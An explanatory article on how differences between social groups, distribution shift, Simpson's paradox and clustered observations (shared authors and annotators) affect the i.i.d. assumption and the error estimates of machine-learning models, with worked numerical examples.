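# Bias and fairness in data collection: how differences between social groups break the i.i.d. assumption

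## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what it guarantees

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. To build a spam filter or a program that flags insulting comments, people collect examples that have already been judged, and a learning algorithm fits a model to them. The usual justification for applying the model to new cases is the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Under this assumption, no observation carries information about another, and all observations, including the new cases, come from the same distribution.

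The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) includes the i.i.d. assumption in its definition of a dataset and warns that practitioners should always check it. Data about people often violate it. People who share a dialect, an age or a country may write and judge in similar ways, and some people are much more likely than others to end up in a dataset. The "right answers" a model learns from can also depend on who gave them. These failures can make a model less accurate than its test results suggest, and worse for some people than for others.

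### Populations, samples and distributions

A population is the whole set of people or cases about which someone wants to know something. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of everyone now eligible to vote in the United States, with their ages, incomes and states of residence. That population is fairly easy to define, but the book's other example, spoken sentences in English, is hard. It is unclear whether a sentence spoken to a dog counts, or whether a greeting that a million people use counts once or a million times. The most important population for a model is its target population, the people or cases on which its makers want it to work.

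A sample is the part of the population that someone observes. In the simplest kind of random sample, every member of the population has the same chance of being included. Social media data don't meet this condition, because people do not join Facebook or Twitter at random. Eszter Hargittai, who studies everyday web use, points out in Northwestern University's *Big data it isn't always better* (2015) that a tally of opinions on such a site covers only those who chose to sign up.

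A distribution lists the values an observation can take and how often each occurs, such as the percentage of voters in each age bracket. Some quantities have no single distribution until someone fixes the conditions. For example, the share of pedestrians carrying umbrellas depends on the day, so a figure for pedestrians in general means little unless we know which days it covers.

Two observations are independent when learning one does not change the odds for the other. Successive spins of a roulette wheel are independent, but a married couple's votes usually are not, because knowing how one spouse voted makes it easier to guess how the other voted.

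Observations are identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution. Ten throws of one loaded die are identically distributed, even though the faces aren't equally likely. If a pollster does half the interviews before a scandal breaks and half afterwards, the responses aren't identically distributed, because public opinion changed in between. Independence and identical distribution can fail separately. The pollster's respondents may still be independent of one another, and two spouses may each be a fair draw from the same electorate even though their answers are dependent.

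To draw an i.i.d. sample of American voters, a researcher would pick one voter from the complete list, with every voter equally likely to be chosen, record the voter's details, put the name back, and pick again.

Exchangeability is a weaker property, which holds when reordering the observations does not change the probability of the whole sequence. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. The fifth card is as likely to be a king as the first, but a king on the first card makes a king on the second less likely, so the cards are not independent. Similarly, shuffling a dataset makes the order of the observations uninformative but does not remove any dependence between them.

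### Learning from labelled items

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from items paired with labels. An item is the thing to judge, such as a comment, an image or a chatbot's reply, and its label is the answer, such as "insulting" or "not insulting". Sometimes events supply the labels. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of predicting from students' homework grades whether they will pass the final exam, with last year's exam results as the labels. No event settles whether a comment is insulting, so those labels come from annotators, people who read the items and record a judgement.

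The learning algorithm then looks for a rule that fits the pairs. A simple rule for the exam example predicts that each new student will get the same result as the student from last year with the closest grades. This rule makes no mistakes on last year's students, provided that no two of them had identical grades and different results, because each student's closest match is that same student. It may still do badly on this year's students, so a model's score on the examples it learned from is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones.

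The remedy, which Hardt (2025) calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is to divide the data into a training set, which developers may use however they like, and a test set, which they hold back to compare the finished models. Developers normally assign items to the two sets at random. Any division would do if the data were i.i.d., but Seldin recommends shuffling first because real files tend to come in some order, such as alphabetical, that may affect the result. The exception is when the order itself matters. For example, training on earlier product reviews and testing on later ones gives an idea of how much the reviews change over time.

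A model is usually scored by its average error, the share of items on which its answer differs from the label. The measured error is this share on the test set. The true error is this share over the entire distribution, which nobody can observe directly. The true error still depends on the labels. If annotators would mislabel a certain kind of comment, a model that makes the same mistake is counted as correct.

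The average also gives every mistake the same weight, which users of a model may not want. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade, while a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, 1,500 times as much.

### What the assumption buys

Without some assumption linking past data to future data, a test result has no bearing on anything beyond the test. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning is blunt about this: in Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, learning without any such assumption is "dead in the water". With the i.i.d. assumption in place, the measured error becomes an estimate of the true error, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

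Pr(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Here Pr is probability, n is the number of test items and ε is the margin, the largest gap someone will tolerate. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin for 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), where ln 40 is about 3.69.

With 1,000 independent test items, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043, so the measured error is within 4.3 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. With 50 items, the margin is √(3.69/100), or 19 points. If a model gets 5 of 50 items wrong, its measured error is 10%, but its true error could be as high as 29% and still be within the margin. The 95% confidence means that at least 95% of the test sets the same procedure could produce give a measured error within the margin of the true error.

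Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* estimates that a one-point margin takes roughly 15,000 items. That figure comes from a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which covers only the case where the measured error is too high. Covering both directions takes about 18,400. A standard large-sample approximation gives about 10,000. The margin shrinks further for a model with few errors. At a true error of 5%, the same approximation gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 points for 1,000 items. Hoeffding's figures are larger because they hold for any model, any distribution and any number of items.

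The proof uses independence and identical distribution at different steps. Score each test item 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and write μ for the true error. The proof studies the expected value of exp(λ·(sum of scores − nμ)) for a positive number λ. This exponential is a product of n factors, one per item. If the items are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. If they are also identically distributed, every score has mean μ, so each of those expected values is at most exp(λ²/8). Markov's inequality then limits the probability of a gap of ε or more in one direction between the test error and μ to exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²), and covering both directions doubles it.

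The proof uses independence when it replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. Seldin stresses that without independence, the proof fails and the conclusion can be false. For example, if a test set consists of 1,000 copies of a single comment, the measured error is either 0% or 100%, just as it would be with one item, but the formula still gives 4.3 points for n = 1,000. Weaker dependence does less damage. Statisticians express this damage as a reduction in the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

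Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent items from different distributions, and it keeps their measured error close to the average of their separate expected errors. But without identical distribution, there is no longer a reason to think this average equals the model's error in use. A test set can therefore give a very stable estimate of the wrong quantity, and collecting more items in the same way only makes that estimate more stable.

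The guarantee also requires developers to settle on the model before anyone looks at the test results. If they choose 20 models beforehand, the margin that holds for all of them at once is 5.8 points with 1,000 items, compared with 4.3 for a single model. If they look at the scores, adjust a model and test it again on the same items, even the wider margin is no longer guaranteed, because the later models depend on the test set.

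The bound also holds in one common case where the draws are not independent. Hoeffding showed that it covers random draws without replacement from a finite list, where each draw changes what is left. Suppose a company checks a finished model on 1,000 comments that a random number generator picks from an archive of 100,000. The 4.3-point bound holds for the archive, even if one person wrote half of it. Whether it holds for next year's comments, or for people who rarely post, depends on how the comments got into the archive.

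### An average over groups

Everything above concerns one number, the average over the distribution from which the test items came. Most populations of interest contain groups: parts that share a social characteristic such as dialect, age, race, gender, class or country. Let P_g be the distribution of items within group g, and π_g that group's share of the population. The distribution of the whole is then a mixture,

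P = Σ π_g P_g

where the sum runs over all the groups and the shares add up to one. To draw an item from P, pick a group with probability π_g and then pick an item from P_g. Repeating this independently gives i.i.d. draws from P, however much the groups differ. A difference between groups is thus no breach of the assumption in itself.

A model's true error is the average of its error rates in each group, weighted by the group's share of the population, so a low overall error can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a large group makes up 95% of the population and a small one 5%, a model that gets 5% of cases wrong in both groups has a true error of 5%. So does a model that gets 3% wrong in the large group and 43% in the small one, since 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%. Hoeffding's bound applies equally to both models and doesn't distinguish them. A test set of 1,000 random items would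 contain about 50 from the small group, which gives a margin of 19 points for that group's error rate. A measured rate of 20% would then be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 39%.

Training has a similar limitation. Liu and Cui (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, observe that traditional algorithms optimise average performance, and that models can overemphasise patterns that hold only in the dominant groups. No bound on the average can determine whether fairness requires equal error rates or some other kind of equality.

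In *Bias in Data and Algorithmic Fairness*, Kristina Lerman, a computational social scientist at the University of Southern California, observes that data often come from groups with different traits and behaviour. She argues that correlations between those traits, the behaviour and the way the data are collected "create dependencies that bias analysis", and that models trained on such data produce invalid conclusions about individuals. Her earlier paper, *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017), traced one such error, Simpson's paradox, through several studies of online behaviour. In Simpson's paradox, a trend across a whole population differs from the trends inside its groups.

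The word "dependencies" in this claim could mean that one observation carries information about another, as with the married couple, which would break independence. It could also mean that a person's group is correlated with their chance of being in the data. Observations collected in that way can be independent of one another and still come from a different distribution than that of the target population.

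## When differences between groups break the assumption and when they do not

It is tempting to go straight from "groups behave differently" to "data about people are not i.i.d." Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. People in group A and people in group B behave differently, so P_A and P_B are different distributions.
2. The dataset contains people from both groups.
3. Each observation from A comes from P_A, and each observation from B comes from P_B.

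The conclusion is that the observations do not all come from the same distribution.

The first two premises are often true. The third is wrong because it describes each observation after its group is known, whereas "identically distributed" describes each observation before it is drawn. Before the draw, every observation has the same probabilities, π_A of coming from A and π_B of coming from B, so every observation has the distribution P. By the same reasoning as the third premise, throws of a die would not be identically distributed, because some land on high numbers and others on low ones. The observations are also independent, because learning that the first person belongs to B does not change the probabilities for the second.

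The third premise holds if a researcher fixes the groups in advance, for example by interviewing 500 people from A and then 500 from B. Those interviews can be independent, but the first 500 follow P_A and the last 500 follow P_B. Shuffling the file afterwards gives every position the same 50/50 mixture but makes the entries slightly dependent, because each person from B makes the next one a little less likely to be from B.

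Random draws can be i.i.d. even when groups differ. The assumption fails if the groups' shares differ between collection and use, or if observations carry information about one another, as when one author wrote many of the comments. Draws can also be i.i.d. but come from the wrong distribution for the question. Someone who wants to know how a model performs on group B needs draws from that group's distribution, P_B, and a guarantee about the overall distribution, P, is not enough.

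Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) write in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* that big data often comes from subgroups with their own characteristics, and that these differences "can bias the data". Their example is an imaginary nutrition study of people at three levels of fitness. Within each level, people who eat more pasta have a lower body mass index, but when the three subgroups are the same size, a line fitted to everyone shows body mass index rising with pasta consumption. If the next study samples one subgroup more heavily, the upward slope almost disappears, although the trends within the subgroups are unchanged. Even if the first study was an i.i.d. sample of its own population, its fitted line could be a poor forecast for the second.

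### When the mix changes

Suppose a model gets 6% of cases wrong in group A and 30% wrong in group B. If A makes up 95% of the population and B 5%, the model's true error is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 30% = 7.2%. If the two groups have equal shares, it is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 30% = 18%. Each additional percentage point in B's share adds 0.24 percentage points to the error, so the same model can have any true error from 6% to 30%, depending on the shares of A and B where people use it.

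A test on 1,000 random items from the first population might well give an error of 7.2%, with a Hoeffding margin of plus or minus 4.3 points. An error of 18% lies far outside that margin, but it does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because the bound from this test covers only the population with 5% from B.

If the testers recorded each item's group, and the error rates within the groups stay the same, they can work out the new figure by changing the weights, but the estimate becomes less precise. With 950 items from A and 50 from B, giving each group half the weight cuts the effective sample size from 1,000 to 190 and widens the margin from 4.3 to 9.9 points, because half of the estimate now depends on 50 items.

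A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution at collection and the distribution in use. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Here, X is the input, such as the text of a comment, and Y is its label.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example: a filter for insulting comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, P(X) | The chance of each label for a given input, P(Y given X) | A sports site adopts the filter, so more comments are about football, but any given comment would get the same label as before |
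| Label shift | How often each label occurs, P(Y) | The inputs that go with each label, P(X given Y) | Insults rise from 5% to 20% of comments during an election, but they read as insults did before |
| Concept shift | The chance of each label for a given input, P(Y given X) | Possibly P(X) | A word that used to be an insult becomes a friendly greeting |
| Subpopulation shift | The groups' shares, π_g | Each group's own distribution, P_g | Teenagers grow from 5% to 50% of users and write as they always did |

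The worked example is a subpopulation shift by construction. Whether it is also another type of shift depends on how A and B differ. If a given input would get the same label in either group, and the groups merely produce different inputs, changing their shares causes a covariate shift. If the groups differ only in how common each label is, it causes a label shift. If the same input tends to get different labels in the two groups, and the group can't be identified from the input, changing the shares changes how likely each label is for that input. This is a concept shift, even though neither group has changed. Error rates of 6% and 30% could occur in any of these cases.

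The distinction matters because a correction for one type can fail on another. Giving more weight to training cases whose inputs will be common in use is a sound response to covariate shift, but it does not correct for labels that have changed. General-purpose methods have also had disappointing results. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, and invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label is the same across several data sources. Liu and Cui cite a 2020 comparison on images in which leading methods of both kinds did not improve on ordinary training, and later work on tabular data in which the robust methods did no better than basic ones. They attribute these results mainly to unchecked assumptions about the data.

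### Harm without any violation

A pooled model, one fitted to all the groups' data together, can also perform poorly for a group when the data are i.i.d. and nothing changes afterwards. Suppose a model classifies comments as jokes or not. A certain phrase is a joke 20% of the time when someone from group A writes it and 90% of the time when someone from group B does. Group A writes 80% of the comments with this phrase and group B writes 20%. The pooled rate is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%, so a model given only the phrase is most accurate if it always answers "not a joke". That answer is wrong for 20% of group A's comments with the phrase and 90% of group B's.

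A learning algorithm that sees only the phrase can do no better than answer "no", which is wrong 34% of the time, because answering "yes" would be wrong 66% of the time. Collecting a million more comments from the same mixture would only make the 34% estimate more precise and make us more certain that "no" is the better answer.

An input that reveals the group does help. The model can then answer "no" for A and "yes" for B, which cuts B's error from 90% to 10% and leaves A's at 20%. The overall error falls from 34% to 18%. The input could be a recorded group label, but the rest of the conversation might also reveal the group.

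Balancing the training data does not fix this. With equal numbers of comments from each group, the pooled rate becomes 55% and the model answers "yes", which is wrong for 80% of A's comments and 10% of B's. The model's answer changes from "no" to "yes" once B supplies more than three sevenths of the comments (about 43%), and the higher error rate moves from B to A.

Mehrabi and colleagues list this kind of failure under aggregation bias, which they define broadly as drawing false conclusions about a subgroup from other subgroups, or from false assumptions about the population. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complicated ways across ethnic groups and genders, so a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. They add that this is true even when the training data represent the groups equally.

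The survey names 23 types of bias in all and places them around a loop, in which data shape a model, the model shapes what users do, and users produce new data. It is a long list with a lot of overlap, as its compilers acknowledge. Sorting the types by what they do to the i.i.d. assumption gives a different picture:

- **Wrong distribution from the start.** Representation bias, population bias and self-selection bias all concern who or what gets into the data, so the data can come from a different distribution than the target population's.
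- **Wrong distribution later.** Temporal bias and emergent bias arise when populations or behaviour change over time.
- **Dependence.** Social bias can make observations dependent, for example when a reviewer sees other people's high ratings and raises a low one to match.
- **No violation needed.** Aggregation bias can occur in a flawless random sample. So can historical bias, where the data accurately reflect a state of affairs that people may not want a model to repeat. The survey's example is an image search for women chief executives that returned few women at a time when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies.

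Simpson's paradox, another of the 23, also belongs among the problems that need no violation.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when splitting the data makes an association disappear or reverse. The best-known case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed 12,763 applications for graduate study there in autumn 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, so it admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at equal rates.

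Individual departments made most of the decisions, so the next step was to find the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments where men and women could be compared, only four showed a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six were significantly biased against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The missing women had applied to departments that turned most people away. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments with more women applicants tended to be harder to enter. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women department by department and added up the results, they got about 1,433. Berkeley had admitted 1,493, or 60 more. (Lerman and Mehrabi and colleagues both describe the case as a lawsuit, but the original paper mentions only allegations.)

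An invented example in the paper shows the arithmetic. One department gets applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each. Another gets applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each. Both departments treat men and women identically, yet together they admit 45% of the men (250 of 550) and 38% of the women (250 of 650).

The six largest Berkeley departments show an actual reversal. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures behind this table:

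| Department | Applicants | Women among applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 4,526 | 41% | 45% | 30% |

More than half of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women applied to either. To correct for this difference, Freedman and colleagues averaged each sex's admission rates across departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The men's admission rate fell from 45% to 39% and the women's rose from 30% to 43%.

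None of this breaks the i.i.d. assumption. Random draws from the Berkeley applications would be i.i.d., and a model given only an applicant's sex would correctly predict a lower chance of admission for women. Its predictions would become inaccurate if the mix of departments women applied to changed. People would also be wrong to take its prediction as proof of how committees treated women.

Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, worked out when such a reversal can happen. Let Y be an outcome, x the value of the variable whose trend is of interest, and c a subgroup. The average outcome at x is

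E[Y | x] = Σ E[Y | x, c] · Pr(c | x)

where the sum runs over the subgroups. As x changes, this average can move because outcomes change inside the subgroups, or because the mix of subgroups changes. A paradox arises when the change in the mix pulls the other way and wins. Two conditions are therefore necessary: the subgroups must be unevenly spread over x, and outcomes must differ between subgroups at the same x. Berkeley met both, since men and women chose different departments and departments had different admission rates.

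In some studies of online behaviour, the subgroups are not social groups. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the person who asked a question can accept one answer as the best. Lerman describes a study that divided users' activity into sessions, or runs of answers without a long break. In the pooled data, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted, as if users improved as they went on. But among sessions of the same length, each successive answer was less likely to be accepted.

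The pooled trend arose because short sessions dropped out of the average. Only sessions with at least two answers contribute to the average for second answers, and the same rule applies at later positions. Short sessions were by far the most common in the data that Alipourfard and colleagues used, with 7.2 million data points from sessions with one answer, 2.6 million from sessions with two and 1.3 million from sessions with three. Users with longer sessions were also more likely to have their answers accepted at any position. Later in the session, the loss of weaker answerers therefore raised the average more than the decline of the remaining ones lowered it.

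Lerman proposes a shuffle test for such cases. The researcher scrambles the data to destroy any real link between the outcome and the variable of interest, then plots the trend again. If the trend persists in the pooled data, it must come from something else, such as the mix of people. If it then disappears when the researcher splits the scrambled data into subgroups, Simpson's paradox may be present. For Stack Exchange, Lerman shuffled the time gaps between each user's answers, which broke up some sessions and merged others. The upward trend remained in the pooled data but largely disappeared among sessions of equal length.

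The test can also support a finding. In a study of online shopping, people spent a larger part of their budget on a purchase the longer they had waited since the last one, which suggested that they needed time to save up. The trend persisted when Lerman randomly swapped the prices, because frequent buyers tend to buy cheap things, so the pooled graph was not evidence for saving up. But among people who had made exactly five purchases, the trend was present in the real data and absent in the shuffled data, which supported the hypothesis.

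It is hard to say how common the paradox is. Alipourfard and colleagues automatically tested 110 pairs made from 11 variables in the Stack Exchange data and found the paradox in seven. They counted a case whenever the pooled trend differed in sign from the average of the subgroups' signs, which is a looser standard than requiring a reversal in every subgroup. Neither their search nor the shuffle test can detect a paradox caused by an unrecorded variable.

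### Averages of places and the behaviour of people

A different mistake, the ecological fallacy, is to infer how individuals behave from a correlation between group averages. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was positive but weak, at 0.118. But the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.619 across the nine census divisions and −0.526 across the 48 states. The sign can flip like this if immigrants settle mostly in places where the native-born are highly literate.

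Even when a group-level correlation has the same sign as the individual-level one, its size can be very different. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. Robinson's explanation was that the percentages of people who are Black and who are illiterate don't show how many are both. In New England, 76,000 people in this age range were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The number who were both could have been anything from 0 to 76,000, and was actually about 4,000.

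Simpson's paradox, aggregation bias and the ecological fallacy are easy to confuse, and researchers do mix the terms. Alipourfard and colleagues, for example, apply "ecological fallacies" to cases in which people drop out of a population over time. Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data that can occur without anyone having made a mistake. Aggregation bias does not require the reversal seen in Simpson's paradox. In the example of the joke, "no" was the best single answer for the whole population but a terrible one for B. The ecological fallacy is to infer something about individuals from group averages, such as one annotator's opinion from the average for the annotator's age bracket. Records of individuals fix the ecological fallacy, because a researcher can calculate the individual correlation directly, but they fix aggregation bias only if they include something that distinguishes the groups.

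### When splitting by group misleads

Lerman recommends splitting the data once a test confirms Simpson's paradox, on the grounds that trends in subgroups are more likely to describe individual behaviour. Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that whether to split depends on what causes what, so splitting is not always safer.

A drug's apparent effect on recovery can reverse when researchers split the patients by a third variable. If that variable is gender, men may have been more likely both to take the drug and to recover regardless. Comparing patients of the same gender removes this bias, so the split figures are right. Suppose instead that the variable is blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering it. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure then removes part of the drug's benefit, so the pooled figures are right. Both explanations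 can produce the same tables, so we cannot tell which figures are right from any calculation on the tables or from the shuffle test.

Under Pearl's back-door criterion for a single variable, splitting by that variable gives the correct effect if the treatment does not influence it and it blocks every non-causal path between treatment and outcome, meaning every path that ends with an arrow into the treatment. Splitting on a common result of two causes distorts the estimate even when the treatment does not influence that result, because it links causes that were independent. Two coin tosses are independent, but among pairs with at least one tail, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second.

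At Berkeley, sex could influence the choice of department, so the right comparison depends on the question. Judging whether committees treated men and women alike requires comparing applicants within departments, because the nine-point gap in overall admission rates, though real, is misleading about the committees. It also requires assuming that the men and women applying to a department were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues made this assumption, though they conceded that in its broadest sense it was false. But holding the department fixed would remove part of the effect that being a woman had on someone's overall chance of getting into graduate school. Bickel and colleagues concluded that upbringing and earlier education steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

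The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives another example, in which the Covid fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The figures for each age group are better for comparing patients of the same age, while the overall figures are better for measuring how deadly the outbreak was among each country's actual patients.

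Pearl's argument also raises a doubt about the Stack Exchange result, because session length depends on when the user stops. If people tend to stop after writing a poor answer, the last answer in a session will be worse than the earlier ones even if nobody gets tired. Shuffling the gaps would remove that pattern too, so the test does not rule out this explanation. But acceptance falls at every position, not just the last, which suggests that this is at most part of the explanation.

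Causes matter less when the goal is only prediction. If the data are i.i.d. and the distribution stays the same in use, an extra input such as group membership can never raise the lowest error a model could achieve. Splitting the data does make estimates less precise, because each part contains fewer cases. Dividing 1,000 test items evenly among 40 combinations of age, gender and country leaves 25 in each, and Hoeffding's margin for 25 items is 27 percentage points. *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) used an algorithm to choose subgroups whose members had similar outcomes. Each subgroup had to contain at least 100 data points, because otherwise the algorithm would have kept splitting until every subgroup was a single point. Even 100 independent items give a margin of nearly 14 percentage points.

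Looking at many groups at once also produces false alarms. Bickel and colleagues examined 85 departments at Berkeley, and the one with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance alone would produce 69 times in 100,000. The probability that at least one of the 85 would look that bad by chance was about 5.7%, so the result was much weaker evidence of bias than it would have been for a department picked at random. For departments with very few women applicants, they considered the evidence worthless in either direction.

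Their department-by-department total of expected admissions compares applicants only within departments, then adds up the differences, so small departments count without having to be judged individually. But opposite biases can cancel. If one department admits 50 too few women and another admits 50 too many, the differences add up to zero, and the unfairness in each department is visible only in the separate figures.

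## Observations that are not independent: shared authors, annotators and networks

A company tests its filter for insulting comments on 10,000 comments by 100 people, who wrote 100 each. If the filter misreads one sarcastic remark, it will probably misread the same author's next one, because people have writing habits. Comments by the same author are therefore not independent, and these 10,000 give less evidence of how the filter will do on comments by new people than 10,000 independent ones would.

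The dependence comes from how the company collected the comments. Comments drawn at random from everything on a site would still be i.i.d. for that site. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated both situations, using authors who differed in how easy their texts were to classify. Confidence intervals that ignored authorship were accurate for a simple random sample of texts but far too narrow when the sample consisted of a few people with many texts each.

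### What clustered comments are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the observations within a cluster are. Here a cluster is one author's comments, and each observation is the filter's score on one comment, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. ρ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from differences between authors:

ρ = variance between authors / (variance between authors + variance within authors)

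ρ is also the correlation between the scores of two comments by the same author. If ρ is 0, knowing the author doesn't help predict the filter's mistakes, and if it is 1, the filter gets either all of an author's comments right or all of them wrong. ρ depends on the quantity being averaged, so the same comments could have a high ρ for spelling and a low one for the filter's mistakes.

Let n be the number of comments, m the number per author and σ² the variance of a single score. If the scores were independent, their sum would have variance nσ². With shared authors, each score also has a covariance of ρσ² with the m − 1 other scores by the same author, which adds n(m − 1)ρσ² to the total. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

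(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 comments carry about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. Confidence intervals widen by a factor of √5.95 ≈ 2.4. At an error rate of 20%, the usual large-sample margin of error grows from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. More comments from the same people would narrow the intervals only slightly, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of authors divided by ρ, which is 2,000 here.

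The margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows more. It would be 1.4 points for 10,000 independent comments, but only the 100 authors' averages are independent of one another, and for 100 observations the margin is 13.6 points. It is this wide because the guarantee has to hold even if ρ is 1.

Kish's formula assumes clusters of equal size. Anglin calls the average cluster size a reasonable substitute when sizes vary, but using the average fails badly if one author wrote a large share of the comments. If one of the 100 people wrote 5,050 comments and the others wrote 50 each, the average is still 100. Counting the pairs of comments that share an author gives a design effect of about 130, so the 10,000 comments carry only as much information as 77 independent ones.

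This problem is especially serious for small groups. If five of the 100 authors belong to a minority, the company has 500 comments from that group. At an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is 3.5 points if the comments are treated as independent. Accounting for the design effect reduces the effective sample size to 84 and widens the margin to 8.6 points. That margin is still too narrow, because five people are too few to show how much authors in the group vary. Anglin recommends a further correction based on the number of people, which reduces the effective sample size to 42 and widens the margin to about 12 points.

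In Anglin's simulations with 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts each and a ρ of about 0.1, nominal 95% intervals that ignored authorship contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Anglin also worked out how best to divide 400 labelled texts among people when the classifier is right 90% of the time. The margin of error is 4.3 points with 10 texts from each of 40 people, and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight people.

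Analysts can also avoid estimating ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models. The method starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores i and j from the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula allows for unequal clusters, but it is reliable only when there are a fair number of clusters.

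How much this matters in practice varies widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models tend to get all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong. With ρ near 0.9, the whole test gives about as much information as 130 independent questions, and the margin of error at 75% accuracy is 7.5 percentage points, instead of the 1.2 it would be if all the questions were independent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering by prompt made practically no difference in data from Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, because prompts there rarely repeat. That check would not detect dependence between votes by the same person.

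### Labels that share an annotator or an item

An annotator usually labels many items, and several annotators usually label each item. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 252 annotators judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in 1,340 conversations, with 60 to 104 annotators per conversation. Every label therefore shares its annotator with some labels and its item with others, a structure statisticians call crossed. Clustering the labels by annotator would still leave the labels for one conversation in many different clusters.

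An invented example shows the cost. Let 100 annotators each label the same 1,000 comments, which gives 100,000 labels. Say 10% of the variance in the labels comes from some annotators being stricter than others, 30% from some comments being more insulting than others, and 60% from everything else. The variance of the average label is then

σ² · (0.10/100 + 0.30/1,000 + 0.60/100,000) ≈ 0.0013σ²

so the 100,000 labels are worth about 770 independent ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 annotators, and labelling more comments would do nothing about it.

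Comparisons between groups of annotators can be even more misleading. If 50 of the annotators are young and 50 are old, and about half of all labels are "insulting", an ordinary regression treats the labels as 50,000 independent observations from each group and gives the age gap a margin of error of 0.6 points. But age differs only between annotators, so the comparison is between two groups of 50 people, and the margin is about 6.2 points. A three-point gap could therefore easily be chance, even though the regression would make the evidence for it look overwhelming.

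Random intercepts deal with this by giving every annotator and every item an adjustment of their own:

label = overall average + group effect + annotator's adjustment + item's adjustment + remainder

An annotator who calls more comments insulting than others do might have an adjustment of +0.1, and a vicious comment might have one of +0.4. The model treats the annotators' adjustments as draws from one distribution and the comments' as draws from another, and estimates how widely each varies. It therefore pulls the estimate for an annotator with only five labels towards the average, since five labels could be extreme by luck. It also compares the gap between young and old annotators with the usual differences among annotators of the same age. A model with a separate fixed adjustment for each annotator could not make that comparison, because the 100 adjustments would absorb the age gap entirely.

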